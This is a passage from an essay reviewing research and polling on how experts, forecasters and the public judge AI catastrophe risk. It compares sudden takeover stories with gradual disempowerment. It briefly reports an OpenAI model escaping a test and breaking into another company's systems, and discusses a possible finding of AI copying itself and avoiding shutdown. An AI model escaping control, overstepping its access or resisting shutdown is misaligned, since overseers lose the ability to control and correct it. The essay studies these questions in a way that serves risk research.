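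The science-funding experiment produced a similar pattern. Among people unfamiliar with the subject, the As-If Machine raised closeness by 0.55 standard deviations compared with the expert's text and moved attitudes by 0.32. Among the rest, it raised closeness by 0.16 and had almost no effect on attitudes.

The simplest explanation that fits both results is that people who know a subject have already heard most of what a new message contains. If so, each repetition of the AI warning should change fewer minds, as people who find the topic stale would expect. People new to the subject may also be more willing to trust a confident speaker, and neither study can rule that out.

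Field's experts are harder to fit into this pattern, because many understood machine learning well but knew little about the arguments for extinction. Of the 111, 63% had never heard of "instrumental convergence" or had heard only the name. The term covers Hinton's point that an AI with almost any goal has reason to survive. Yet reading about the danger had no detectable effect on the group. The sample may have been too small to show one, or expertise in a neighbouring field may make people more confident in the opinion they already have.

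Field suggests that scepticism about AI risk may come more from unfamiliarity with the research than from disagreement with it. Experts who knew about instrumental convergence were less likely to think that people overstate the risks, but the correlation was only −0.23, so familiarity accounted for about 5% of the variation in their answers. Worry about AI could also lead to familiarity, since people who worry have more reason to read about it.

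### The comparison nobody has made

None of these studies compares a sudden takeover with an undramatic pathway told equally vividly. Ward and colleagues varied vividness while keeping the type of harm the same. Field compared a vivid scenario with a sober argument, but both were about advanced AI escaping control. Neuroscience News' *People Worry More About Today's AI Harms Than Future Catastrophes* reports other experiments, with more than 10,000 people, that compared future catastrophes with harms AI already causes, rather than two routes to the same catastrophe.

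AI Impacts' polls come closest to testing whether drama makes a catastrophe more believable, though they do not seem to have been designed for it. The arguments that raised estimates of AI risk most were about ordinary human processes getting out of hand, for example because AI speeds everything up or because powerful people want bad things. Arguments about dangerous new agents, such as AI as a second intelligent species, raised them less. If drama made a catastrophe more believable, the arguments about new agents should have raised estimates more. But these were all arguments, not stories, so they were probably about equally vivid, though nobody measured that. Each had only about 45 readers, and AI Impacts describes the work as small and scrappy. One of the arguments that did well was also about catastrophic tools, which could easily feature in a thriller.

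A proper test would need two stories of the same length that both end with people permanently losing control. In one, a single AI would seize power within weeks. In the other, offices, companies and ministries would hand over their work to AI across thirty years. Researchers would revise the drafts until trial readers rated them equally vivid, and a control group would read something unrelated. Participants would then estimate the chance of each route and of no catastrophe, and separately say how worried they were. They would answer the same questions again a week later.

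The test would have to be large. Ashkinaze and colleagues planned for about 300 people in each group, which gave them an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.23 standard deviations. Detecting a difference as small as the one Ward found between single victims and statistics would take about 1,300 people in each group.

Writing the slow story would probably be harder than finding readers for it. Ward's result suggests giving it a single victim, perhaps a woman whose payments from the tax office stop keeping up with the price of food. But about 13% of the complaints about the science-funding stories were that people had focused on their own predicament and thought less about funding as a policy. Readers of the slow story might likewise feel sorry for the woman without noticing that she could no longer vote out the tax office's software.

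## Whether forecasters take undramatic pathways seriously

Nobody has run that experiment, but forecasters have estimated the likelihood of AI disasters of many sizes, including some with very dull causes. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* has the newest estimates. The institute surveyed AI experts, members of the public, and superforecasters, who are people with an excellent record on short-range forecasting questions, between 19 May and 10 June 2026.

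The median expert gave a 62% chance that an AI-driven event will kill at least 50 people or do $100 billion of damage before the end of 2050. The median superforecaster gave 70%, and the public gave 35%. Superforecasters were more pessimistic than experts here, although they have tended to give much lower odds of extinction from AI. Both groups thought that such an event, if it happens at all, has a one-in-four chance of happening by 2031. For the experts, that implies roughly a 16% chance by then (0.62 × 0.25).

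Forecasters most often expected the event to come from cyberattacks or from errors that AI introduces into critical infrastructure. Military systems that use AI came next, followed by transport accidents and deliberate use of AI as a weapon. An error in a power grid has no villain and is the kind of cause that Liu and colleagues accused researchers of neglecting, but these forecasters put such errors near the top.

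But 50 deaths is a low threshold. A single plane crash could meet it, and the world would recover. The answers show that forecasters believe undramatic causes can produce ordinary disasters, which is a much weaker claim than that human control could end undramatically.

The public's lower figure is harder to interpret. People who read about an AI-driven event may not think of a failed water system, and support theory would then predict a low answer. They may also trust engineers more than the specialists do.

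### A tenth of humanity

The institute also asked about a far larger catastrophe, in which AI kills more than a tenth of the world's population within five years. Experts answered for two different worlds. In the slow one, AI is still only a capable assistant in 2030. In the rapid one, it matches or surpasses the best humans at both mental and physical tasks. These are the median experts' estimates:

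| AI progress by 2030 | Catastrophe by 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Rapid | 1% | 5% | 10% |

In their written reasons, optimists and pessimists agreed that faster progress leaves society less time to adapt. They disagreed about whether a disaster would ever get this large, because some expected smaller disasters to frighten governments into acting first.

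That hope has some basis. The median expert and the median superforecaster both gave a 50% chance that the United States, Britain or the European Union would restrict an AI system's first public release on safety grounds by 2030. On 12 June, two days after the survey closed, the American government suspended foreigners' access to two of Anthropic's models, though this didn't count as a restriction on a first release because the company had already released them. But governments respond to dangers they can see, and in the tax office example a minister would never have reason to order a suspension.

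In the rapid world, experts put the chance of a catastrophe on this scale from any cause at 15% by 2100, and the median expert attributed about two-thirds of that risk to AI. In the slow world, AI's share was roughly 30%. Some of those who gave AI a large share argued that it is becoming so involved in every route to catastrophe that it is hard to imagine one without it. This is close to Liu and colleagues' view that AI makes a society's other weaknesses worse.

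The question closest to slow political decline was about democracy. The Economist Intelligence Unit classes only two of the ten largest economies, China and Russia, as authoritarian, and forecasters expected about the same number in 2040. But assuming rapid AI progress, the median expert gave a roughly 25% chance that at least two of the other eight would become authoritarian by then. That is five times the chance experts gave, under the same assumption, of AI killing a tenth of humanity by 2050. Experts seem to find political decay much more plausible than mass death. However, people run authoritarian states, and such states have fallen before, so the forecast doesn't show that anyone expects humans to lose control permanently.

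### Why the sceptics expect it later

The largest gaps between forecasters concern extinction. In *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues describe how 22 people who disagreed about it tried to work out why in April and May 2023, a method known as adversarial collaboration. The 11 sceptics were nine superforecasters and two AI experts. The 11 concerned participants were experts the researchers found through the effective altruism movement and Open Philanthropy, the foundation that funded the study.

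The participants read, argued and made forecasts for eight weeks. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on this and the median concerned participant 31. By the end, the concerned group's median estimate of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 had fallen from 25% to 20%, and the sceptics' had risen from 0.10% to 0.12%. Little of this small convergence came from the debate. Three of the six concerned participants who lowered their estimates said they did so because policymakers and the public had started paying attention to AI risk after the release of GPT-4.

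Each side could summarise the other's arguments well, so ignorance of them doesn't explain the gap. Both also thought AI would probably outperform people at more than 95% of economically relevant intellectual work by 2100. The sceptics put the chance at 90% and the concerned group at 88%.

The gap between the concerned and sceptical groups nearly closed when Rosenberg and colleagues asked about a wider set of bad outcomes over the next 1,000 years. These were extinction caused by AI, misaligned AI halving the human population, and AI lowering average well-being below 4 out of 10. The concerned group gave a 40% chance that at least one would happen, and the sceptics gave 30%. The concerned group expected most of the danger before 2100, while the sceptics spread it more evenly over the millennium.

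The longer period doesn't account for the whole change in the sceptics' answer. If their 30% risk were spread evenly over the period, about 2.7% would fall before 2100 (1 − 0.7^0.077, since 77 years is 7.7% of the period), which is more than 20 times the 0.12% they gave for an existential catastrophe. Either they expected the danger to grow in later centuries, or they thought AI much more likely to make people miserable than to wipe them out, or, probably, both.

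Part of the sceptics' reasoning was that the world usually changes slowly. One of them, whom the researchers call James, said his view would be substantially different for the 22nd, 23rd or 24th century, partly because "it would take a long time to try to kill all the humans". The concerned group started instead from the precedent that the arrival of a more intelligent species has often led to the extinction of less intelligent ones.

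The sceptics also distrusted theoretical arguments with many steps. Another sceptic, Claire, said that extinction would require many steps, many of them improbable. The ten-step takeover story that comes to 11% illustrates the same objection, and readers of the Forecasting Research Institute's summary gave some of the same replies. One pointed out that the concerned group had described survival as the outcome that needs many things to go right, and that the sceptics had left this out of their summary of the other side. Another thought that people who predict a break with history have to explain why it will happen, so their arguments are bound to be longer. A third answered that this is no excuse, because long arguments about the future are usually wrong, and an argument that fails to persuade people with a good forecasting record is probably not good enough.

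The belief that the world changes slowly is a reason to doubt sudden extinction, but not a slow loss of influence. Distrust of long arguments applies to both scenarios.

Rosenberg and colleagues came close to asking about that loss directly. They asked when, if ever, AI would displace humans as the main force determining the future, with at least as much power over people as people had over other species in 2023. The concerned group's median answer was 2045, and the sceptics' was 2450. So the typical sceptic, who put the chance of extinction by 2100 at about 1 in 800, still expected AI to gain this much power over humans, but about four centuries later than the concerned group did. The researchers didn't ask whether this would be bad, and they noted that some participants might not think so. But another sceptic also took the prospect of powerful AI seriously, writing that AIs "could (and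 likely will) eventually have massive power".

The study also looked for events before 2030 that would change people's minds. The event expected to narrow the gap most was a finding, by METR or a similar organisation, that AI systems could copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid shutdown outside the laboratory. The median sceptic gave this a 1% chance, and would raise their estimate of the risk of existential catastrophe from about 0.1% to 1% if it happened. The concerned group gave it a 25% chance, and would lower their estimate of the risk from 25% to about 23% if it didn't. Learning whether it had happened should close only about 5% of the gap between a typical pair of opponents.

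Sceptics are reasonable to want a demonstration of danger, but gradual disempowerment might never provide one. Its early signs would be economic, and Rosenberg and colleagues found that near-term economic effects would do little to settle the disagreement about extinction. That makes sense, but it also means that people on both sides could watch the first stages of a slow decline without changing their forecasts much.

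### What safety researchers thought would go wrong

The slow pathway had early supporters among professional AI risk researchers. A 2020 survey sent to 135 researchers in AI safety and governance received 75 replies. Respondents assumed that AI had caused an existential catastrophe and divided the probability among five scenarios and "other". The median share for each of the five was between 10% and 12.5%, and the median for "other" was 20%.

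Two of the five scenarios came from Christiano's *What failure looks like*, one from each half of the post. A third was the classic story of a single superintelligence taking over. The scenario in which machines pursue whatever people can measure therefore did about as well as the most famous one in the field. 69% of respondents had become less confident in the superintelligence story since entering the field, though some may have come to think that another disaster would happen first.

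The researchers disagreed about how likely each scenario was, even though the medians were similar. At least one person gave each scenario 70% or more, while 77% of respondents gave at least one scenario 5% or less. They were also unsure of their answers, with a median confidence of 2 on a scale from 0 to 6. The popularity of "other" is a reason not to treat the published stories as a complete list. Most of the alternatives that respondents described had never appeared in public, and support theory suggests that people give too little weight to possibilities that aren't named in a question.

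A more recent survey, in February 2026, covered 59 attendees of the Summit on Existential Security, a small meeting for leading people in the field. Their median estimate for human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100 was 25%, with answers from 5% to 95%. Respondents also rated whether each risk needed less or more effort, on a scale from −2 to +2. "AI-enabled human takeover", such as a permanent authoritarian state, averaged +0.78, with 43 of the 59 wanting more effort. Takeover by misaligned AI averaged −0.14, mainly because of respondents who expected highly capable AI after 2032.

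Jan Kulveit, lead author of *Gradual Disempowerment*, objected to the sample. He described an echo chamber in which organisers invite people partly because they share a set of ideas, give them memos by prominent members of the group to read, poll them, and then announce that the field's leaders agree. He guessed that the invitees represented about 30% of thinking about existential risk. An organiser replied that attendees themselves had voted the most popular memos to the top, and that many had probably answered the survey before reading the memos.

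Kulveit also thought the question was confusing, since some people may have wanted to expand everything and others to divide a fixed budget. Either way, it measured priorities, and someone can think misaligned AI is the greatest danger but still want the next researcher to work on something more neglected. A dictator who uses AI to seize permanent power is also a traditional villain, so enthusiasm for preventing this is weak evidence of interest in catastrophes without a villain.

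### Disasters that the questions can't count

Most of these numbers don't measure what forecasters think of a slow loss of control, because the questions exclude it. The 2026 panel's threshold, for example, was the death of 10% of humanity within five years. If AI-run businesses gradually priced people out of food and medicine, and 2% of those still alive died of it every year, then any five-year period would kill about 9.6% of those alive at its start (1 − 0.98^5), just under the threshold. After 50 years, about 64% of the original population would have died (1 − 0.98^50), and a forecaster who foresaw all of it could correctly have answered 0%.

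A decline in which nobody dies is even further outside the definitions. Rosenberg and colleagues counted extinction or an "unrecoverable collapse", meaning that for at least a million years, either the population stays below 1 million or the world economy stays below $1 trillion a year (about 1% of its 2022 size). A world where people live comfortably on payments from a state they can't influence would count as neither.

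| Question | What counts | Would a peaceful, permanent loss of control count? |
|---|---|---|
| 2026 panel | AI kills over 10% of humanity within five years | No |
| 2023 study, main question | Extinction or a million-year collapse | No |
| 2023 study, 1,000-year question | Extinction, a halved population or very low well-being | Only if people were miserable |
| 2023 study, displacement date | AI has as much power over people as people have over other species | Yes, but so would a change people welcomed |
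| 2020 scenario survey | Includes humanity falling permanently and drastically short of its potential | Yes |
| 2026 summit survey | Extinction or permanent disempowerment | Yes, but in the same figure as extinction |

The Forecasting Research Institute acknowledged that its definition of "AI takeover" might not match people's intuitions about which futures are good or bad. Its preference for measuring deaths is understandable, since forecasters need questions that can eventually be settled, and deaths are easier to count than lost influence. But that need can't justify the million-year collapse, since nobody will be able to check whether it happened. Summit attendees discussed loss of control, which is harder to measure. One put extinction below 10% but gave permanent disempowerment a significant chance, while another wondered how much control most people have over their lives even now.

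Some parts of the slow pathway are easy to measure, such as the share of adults in the labour force. In another forecasting exercise, experts predicted what would happen to the American labour force if AI surpassed people at many mental and physical tasks. They expected the share of adults working or looking for work to fall from 62% to 55% by 2050, with AI responsible for about half of the fall, or around 10 million jobs. Even assuming such capable AI, they expected most workers to still be needed, so the first step of gradual disempowerment wouldn't get far within 25 years. This is probably the most direct evidence that experts doubt the slow pathway, though we can infer little from it about wages or what happens after 2050.

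Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, used a much broader definition of catastrophe. They ran a Delphi study, in which experts answer anonymously, see one another's answers and reasons, and revise their own. Over three rounds in late 2025, 272 experts judged 24 AI risks over the next five years. They estimated an 18% chance that the concentration of power would have catastrophic results if governments and companies took no new measures. That was close to the 21.5% they gave AI with dangerous capabilities, the highest figure the paper lists for the five most severe risks.

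This is weaker evidence than it appears that experts take an undramatic danger almost as seriously as a spectacular one, because "catastrophic" covered a wide range of harms. The full scale, which MIT FutureTech published, includes more than a million deaths, a total surveillance state, "authoritarian lock-in" and financial losses of $100 billion, about a thousandth of what the world produces in a year. Experts had to use the highest level that any type of harm reached, so one who gave 18% might have been thinking of permanent tyranny or of a financial loss that size. Saeri and colleagues concede that lock-in might belong at the same level as more than 100 million deaths.

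The broad definition helps explain why these figures are so much higher than those from forecasting tournaments, which ranged from 0.01% to 0.35% for AI catastrophe by 2030. In one of those tournaments, an event had to cause around 800 million deaths to count as a catastrophe. The Delphi experts were also specialists in AI risk with no particular record as forecasters. They estimated probabilities only for risks in their own areas, which they may have been especially worried about.

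Saeri and colleagues also suspect a bias in the other direction. They write that experts may have found it easier to picture the severity thresholds for security threats than for "gradual socioeconomic shifts", which could have distorted the ratings. The worry about vividness therefore applies to specialists too. The study can't show how large any such effect was, because the experts didn't rate versions of the slow risks written to be easier to picture.

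Experts did think the slower risks would be hard to fix. When they assumed that governments and companies made pragmatic, cost-effective efforts, their estimated chance of catastrophe from competition between AI developers fell from about 17% to 7%, while their estimate for concentrated power fell only from 18% to 11%. Their estimate for inequality and unemployment also stayed at 11%. One participant called the concentration of power "perhaps the most stubbornly persistent risk", because the organisations building AI are well placed to collect its benefits.

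Of the 24 risks, the loss of human agency and autonomy is the closest to gradual disempowerment. MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence* defines it partly as delegating key decisions to AI in a way that could leave people disempowered. Even with the pragmatic efforts, experts gave this risk, like every other on the list, at least a 5% chance of a catastrophe. But five years is too short for most of the tax office's story, so a low rating wouldn't mean that experts dismissed the later stages.

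Surveys of opinion can miss the slow pathway too. Field found that the 111 experts he surveyed fell into two camps, one that saw AI as a controllable tool and one that saw it as an uncontrollable agent. None of the nine statements in his survey concerned a slow loss of human influence. Of the experts, 37% agreed that future AIs would be tools without goals of their own, and 35% agreed that people could always turn off an AI that behaved badly. Those answers look reassuring about a rebellious machine but are weak evidence about gradual disempowerment, which doesn't require one.

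### Forecasters who expected too little

Superforecasters' doubts about extinction carry weight because of their record, but their recent record on AI is poor. In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026), the writer Benjamin Todd compared 18 months of forecasts with what happened. Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most, AI experts underestimated it less, and the heads of AI companies slightly overestimated it.

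Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined $90 billion in annualised revenue by the end of 2026, and the companies passed $100 billion by July. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median guess was that AI would solve a famous open problem in mathematics, such as a Millennium Prize problem, in about 2054. Todd writes that AI seems to have solved one in September 2026. Todd, who sits on the panel that answered the 2026 risk questions, was more bullish than most of its members, but he still predicted that AI would score only 32% on FrontierMath, a very hard mathematics test, by the end of 2026. It had reached 94% by September.

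Other forecasters did better. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* reports that the median prediction for FrontierMath at the end of 2025 was 40%, and the actual score was 40.7%. Predictions for several other tests were fairly close. The exception was Cybench, a test of hacking ability, where forecasters expected 62% and AI scored 82%. Todd's "almost everyone" is a little too strong, though most of the large errors he found were in the same direction.

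The 2026 risk estimates make it possible to see roughly how much this matters. If slow and rapid progress were the only two possibilities, the chance of AI killing a tenth of humanity by 2100 would be:

P(catastrophe) = P(rapid) × 10% + P(slow) × 2%

Someone who raised the chance of rapid progress from 20% to 60% after reading Todd should raise their estimate of the catastrophe from 3.6% to 6.8%. That is a large change, but even certainty about rapid progress would raise the estimate only to 10%, whereas the two sides in the 2023 study differed by a factor of more than 160. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports that the panel's members revised their forecasts in the previous round, so they may already have made part of the correction.

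Todd's results weaken one of the sceptics' reasons. James expected powerful AI to take a long time to arrive, and forecasters who share that expectation have recently been wrong about the pace. He also thought an AI would need time to become misaligned and more time to kill everybody, and mathematics scores and revenue figures aren't evidence about either claim. Nor do the results show that the concerned group is right, because an AI that improves quickly may still do what its makers want.

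The scores also don't show that a sudden takeover is more likely than a slow decline. Faster progress would bring a dangerous superintelligence closer, and it would also let companies replace their workers sooner. Most of the cautious forecasters, including Todd, correctly expected AI to have no large effect on GDP or employment by now. In the labour force forecasts, too, experts disagreed mainly about what very capable AI would do to the economy, and much less about how soon it would arrive.

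## Whether the public takes undramatic harms seriously

Semafor's *Americans see AI more negatively, poll finds* reports that in a 2026 survey by Bentley University and Gallup, nearly eight in ten Americans expected AI to reduce the number of jobs in the country over the next decade, and only 6% expected it to increase. Job loss is about as undramatic as a harm from AI can be, and it is also the first step of gradual disempowerment. But most Americans also tell pollsters they worry about extinction, and the figures for both fears depend heavily on how the pollster asks.

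### What Americans feared in late 2026

In Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published on 30 September, 38% of Americans said they were very concerned that future AI systems could threaten human survival, and another 35% were somewhat concerned. In a Politico poll of more than 2,000 adults the same month, about two-thirds saw at least a "moderate" chance that advanced AI could destroy humanity, and 17% were almost certain that it could (Landymore, *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI*, 2026). Only 26% shared the critics' view that AI leaders' warnings were a marketing stunt.

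Extinction came last, however, when pollsters asked the same people to rate it alongside other harms. These are the results of an October survey for ABC News and the Washington Post, from ABC News' *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers* (2026):

| Possible result of the growth of AI | Share of Americans who call it a high risk |
|---|---|
| AI hacks secure computer systems | 73% |
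| Many jobs disappear | 65% |
| People lose the ability to make their own decisions without AI | 62% |
| Economic inequality increases | 54% |
| Humans go extinct | 33% |

Jobs, decisions and inequality all came well ahead of extinction, and all three harms can happen without a villain. This is the most useful comparison of dramatic and undramatic harms in the 2026 polls, because the same people rated each harm on the same scale. The result doesn't show that respondents underrate extinction, since job losses are more likely. But it is hard to reconcile with the idea that the public notices only dangers that would make a good film.

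Chapman University's annual survey of American fears points the same way. Marketplace's *Americans increasingly fear AI, new survey finds* (2026) reports that AI harming the political process ranked third, behind corrupt officials and another world war, and AI hurting the economy ranked seventh. AI had never been in the top ten before. Tangermann (2026), in *Americans Are Officially More Scared of AI*, adds that fear of AI outranked fear of a loved one becoming seriously ill. Chapman ranks fears by how many people say they are afraid or very afraid, though, so the ranking shows how common each fear is, not which harm people would rather avoid.

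The rise may also be partly due to the survey listing more AI fears, which gave AI more chances to reach the top ten. In Chapman University's *The Chapman Survey of American Fears, Wave 11* (2025), the only entry under "Artificial Intelligence" was AI replacing people at work, which frightened 49.2% of respondents. The 2026 list had at least five AI fears, covering politics, the economy, the environment, work and personal relationships. Chapman collected the answers in the spring, so they can't be a reaction to Coxon's resignation in September.

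People also fear villains, but mostly human ones. In a Quinnipiac poll, 52% said they worried more about humans using AI to harm humanity, while 33% said they worried more about autonomous AI agents doing so. The question had no option for unintended harm.

### Worried when asked

A few months before Coxon resigned, the magazine The Argument polled 3,008 registered voters. Its article *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (2026) reports that 27% thought AI was likely to cause human extinction, but only 6% listed AI as one of their top two issues. A quarter of all respondents thought extinction was likely and didn't list AI.

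These figures also show that voters who thought AI would probably end humanity were hardly more likely than others to treat it as a top issue. Of all voters, 27% thought extinction likely and 25% thought so but didn't list AI, so about 2% did both. That is roughly 7% of those who expected extinction (2 ÷ 27). About 4% of all voters listed AI but didn't expect extinction, which is roughly 5% of everyone who didn't expect it (4 ÷ 73). Both results are approximate because the figures are rounded.

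Someone who can pick only two issues may care about AI but still choose housing costs and health care, because a politician can do something about those this year. People also support action on AI when a pollster suggests it. In Quinnipiac's September poll, 86% wanted AI companies to meet independent safety standards even if that slowed development.

Lakshya Jain, who directs The Argument's polling, thinks the danger stays theoretical to people until they see its effects in their own lives. Another of the poll's results supports him. Voters opposed banning automation in most industries but made exceptions for software engineering and manufacturing, the two most exposed to AI so far. The result also lends some support to Jedlička, who expected skilled professionals to resist early.

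AI ranks low in other countries too. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) describes a June 2025 survey of about 2,000 people in each of five countries (the United States, Britain, France, Germany and Poland). Respondents ranked AI as a less important problem than war, climate change, mental health and unemployment. Asking people to rank AI reminds them of it, unlike an open question such as the one behind the Ipsos index.

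A poll can find that nearly everyone is worried about AI or that hardly anyone is, depending on whether the pollster or the respondent raises the subject, and both findings can be accurate. Eileen Yam, who runs surveys on science and society at the Pew Research Center, told the podcast 80,000 Hours that AI isn't at the front of most people's minds. When Pew lets people answer "not sure", a fifth or slightly more do so on some questions.

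### How the question changes the answer

Roser (2026), in *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive*, compares five random-sample surveys of American attitudes to AI. He leaves out polls of volunteers who sign up online, because these can be badly wrong. One such poll found that 20% of Americans under 30 thought the Holocaust was a myth, but when Pew put the question to a random sample, the figure was 3%.

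Surveys with good samples still get different answers when they offer different options. Pew lets people say they are equally concerned and excited about AI, and 37% did so in June 2026. Only 9% were more excited than concerned. In the Bentley-Gallup survey, 9% also had a positive view, while nearly 40% said AI does more harm than good. But when Quinnipiac University Poll (2026) asked in March whether AI would do more harm or more good in people's daily lives, without a middle option, 55% said harm and 34% said good. Both shares were higher because people who would have chosen the middle had to pick a side.

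People also seem less radical when a poll offers a middle option. In the Politico poll, 48% agreed that AI is advanced enough to justify pausing its development. Quinnipiac offered four options for the pace of development, and only 30% wanted companies to stop until the safety of powerful systems could be evaluated, while 47% wanted them to slow down.

Questions about extinction vary even more. YouGov's *Vast majorities of Democrats and Republicans are concerned about technology's effect* asked about any technology, not AI specifically.

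| Pollster and month in 2026 | What people agreed with | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Quinnipiac, September | Somewhat or very concerned that AI could potentially threaten human survival | 73% |
| Politico, September | At least a moderate chance that AI could destroy humanity | About 67% |
| YouGov, March | Somewhat or very concerned that a technology will end the human race | 41% |
| ABC News, October | A high risk of human extinction | 33% |
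| The Argument, May and June | Extinction because of AI is likely | 27% |

The differences between the figures probably come more from the wording of the questions than from timing. Timing may explain some of the variation, because Coxon's warning came before the two highest figures, but the October survey also came after it, and its figure is less than half of Quinnipiac's. Someone who puts the risk at 2% can honestly say they are concerned that AI "could potentially" threaten survival, but would probably not call extinction likely. Roser takes the 73% to mean that most Americans believe there is a risk, which is fair, but the figure doesn't show that they think the risk is large.

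The public's numerical estimates of extinction risk can differ greatly between versions of a survey. *Forecasting Existential Risks* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2023) reports the results of a 2022 Forecasting Research Institute tournament in which superforecasters and experts estimated the chances of various catastrophes, along with surveys of the public. The public's median estimate of the risk of extinction was 5% in one version of the survey and 1 in 15 million in another.

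The second figure is 750,000 times smaller than the first. By comparison, experts in the tournament put the chance of AI causing extinction by 2100 at 3% and superforecasters put it at 0.38%, an eightfold difference. The two versions of the public survey showed different examples of probabilities, and one asked for percentages while the other asked for odds, so it isn't clear which change mattered more.

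The answer scale and the examples could both affect the results. On a percentage scale, most people answer in whole numbers, so someone who means "very unlikely" may write 1 or 5. When answering in odds, the same person can add as many zeros as they like, and the examples suggest how many would be reasonable. Most of these people probably had only a vague sense that extinction was unlikely until they were asked, and then chose a number that fit the format.

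This makes any single figure for the public's estimate of the risk almost worthless, but it doesn't invalidate experiments that compare two groups' answers to the same question. Johanna's frightening article still raised estimates above the control group's, whatever those estimates mean. Two-thirds of respondents told Politico there was at least a moderate chance of AI destroying humanity, which is also hard to reconcile with the 35% chance that the public gave a far smaller AI disaster in the 2026 expert panel's survey. Perhaps "moderate" means 10% to many of Politico's respondents.

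### Whether talk of extinction crowds out everyday harms

Marcus and Lennard complain that talk of apocalypse distracts people from the harm AI is already doing, and Agar and Vilaça fear that Skynet scenarios use up people's limited capacity for worry. Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi, political scientists at the University of Zurich, tested the idea in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, which the journal PNAS published in 2025.

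They ran three online experiments with a total of 10,800 people in the United States and Britain, and registered their plans in advance so that they couldn't pick a convenient analysis afterwards. Some participants read news headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic danger, others read headlines about immediate harms such as bias and misinformation, and others read about AI's benefits. Participants then gave their opinions on the different risks.

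The catastrophic headlines made people more concerned about catastrophic risks but no less concerned about immediate harms. People were still much more concerned about the immediate harms. This is strong evidence against the simplest version of the complaint, that reading about extinction makes people stop caring about biased software.

The study doesn't rule out all distraction. Participants could express more concern about one risk without expressing less about another, but newspapers have limited front-page space and parliaments have limited time for debate. Extinction could crowd out other subjects in both places even if readers' worries didn't change. Reading a headline is also very brief exposure, whereas critics such as Ball object to years of coverage.

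### Jobs, children and extinction

In October 2025, Trippenbach and colleagues asked 1,063 Americans which short messages about AI would do most to get them to act, for example by signing a petition or writing to a representative. Two of the researchers work at the Seismic Foundation, which campaigns to involve the public in AI risk. There were 18 messages, three on each of six themes. Each person answered 15 questions. Each question showed four of the messages at random, and the person picked the most and least compelling.

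Messages about jobs did best on average, followed by messages about children, which performed the most consistently. Messages about weapons of mass destruction had modest success. People were more likely to reject messages about inequality, mental health and extinction. Extinction had the lowest score, and it came last or second to last in most demographic groups, but fourth among people aged 18 to 24.

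Trippenbach and colleagues propose three causes. People avoid reminders of their own death. They also underestimate exponential growth, so a scenario such as *AI 2027*, in which AI speeds up its own improvement, feels unrealistic. Finally, they pay more attention to things they can relate to their own lives, and nobody has experienced an AI takeover.

The first explanation fits the results poorly. Messages about weapons of mass destruction also remind people of death, yet they did better than messages about extinction. In focus groups, people discussing children kept returning to Sewell Setzer and Adam Raine, teenagers who killed themselves after long conversations with chatbots, so the subject of death evidently didn't put them off. The third explanation fits much better, because a parent can imagine losing a child far more easily than human extinction. But Trippenbach and colleagues admit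 that they have no direct experimental evidence for any of these mechanisms in the case of AI.

The method is good at revealing which messages people prefer, because nobody can call them all excellent, but it doesn't show how persuasive each message is on its own. One of the four has to come last, so an extinction message could rank last even if many readers would sign a petition after reading it.

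There were also only three messages per theme. Each message appeared about 3,500 times (1,063 × 15 × 4 ÷ 18), so its score is fairly precise, but one badly written message can lower a whole theme's average. In the mental health theme, for example, one message told a very short story about an AI therapist that made somebody doubt "what's even real anymore", and people disliked it so much that the theme's average fell below zero. Without it, the average was about zero. The extinction messages may have had a similar problem, or the theme may be unpopular.

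What people say would make them act can differ from what they do. AI Impacts found that the arguments people rated as compelling were not always the ones that changed their estimates, and Seismic's focus groups suggest a similar gap. Participants cared deeply about jobs but rarely saw them as a reason for political action, and often thought it was up to them to retrain. The theme that won the test might therefore lead many people to retrain but few to write to Congress.

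Trippenbach and colleagues believe the danger of extinction is real and want governments to reduce it. They hope that public anger about jobs and children will lead to safety testing, independent audits and liability rules, which would also help prevent a catastrophe, but they concede that it might lead only to age limits on chatbots. Their aims don't make the results wrong, and they tried to keep the messages similar in length. But they wrote the messages themselves, and had already argued that extinction was a poor theme. They also cite *The Day After* as a film that influenced public opinion, although polls at the time found hardly any change.

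Much has happened since October 2025. An OpenAI model escaped from a test and broke into another company's systems, and Coxon resigned. The effect on opinion depends on the question:

- The share of Americans who are more concerned than excited about AI was 52% in 2023, 50% in 2025 and 52% in June 2026, according to Pew Research Center (2026).
- The share who expect AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives rose from 44% in April 2025 to 55% in March 2026, in Quinnipiac's polls. In September, after Coxon's thread, it was 53%.
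- The share of liberals concerned about AI ending humanity rose from 42% in 2023 to 61% in 2026, while the share of conservatives went from 45% to 44%, according to YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*.

Trippenbach and colleagues wrote that there was no strong evidence of growing concern about existential risk. There is now such evidence for liberals, though not for conservatives, so extinction messages might do better in a new test, at least with liberals. But Quinnipiac's figures changed only slightly between March and September, which suggests that even Coxon's warning did little to alter people's general opinion of AI.

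### One problem after another

A campaigner can start with everyday harms and lead up to extinction. Engagious, an American research firm, tried this with groups of conservative and liberal men and women in July and August 2026. It used dial tests, in which people turn a dial to show how they are reacting as they listen to a message. According to Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026), the most effective message began with current problems such as jobs, data centres and harm to children, moved on to emerging problems and then future catastrophes, and ended with laws that might help.

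In the first round, Engagious tested a message that people should worry about catastrophe because Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei had warned about it. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives did not. By the second round, the full story of OpenAI's escaped model had come out, and Engagious used that instead of the warnings. Most participants had never heard of the incident, and many were horrified. Engagious calls the persuasive effect "sizable", without giving a figure, and says that future dangers no longer seemed like fearmongering.

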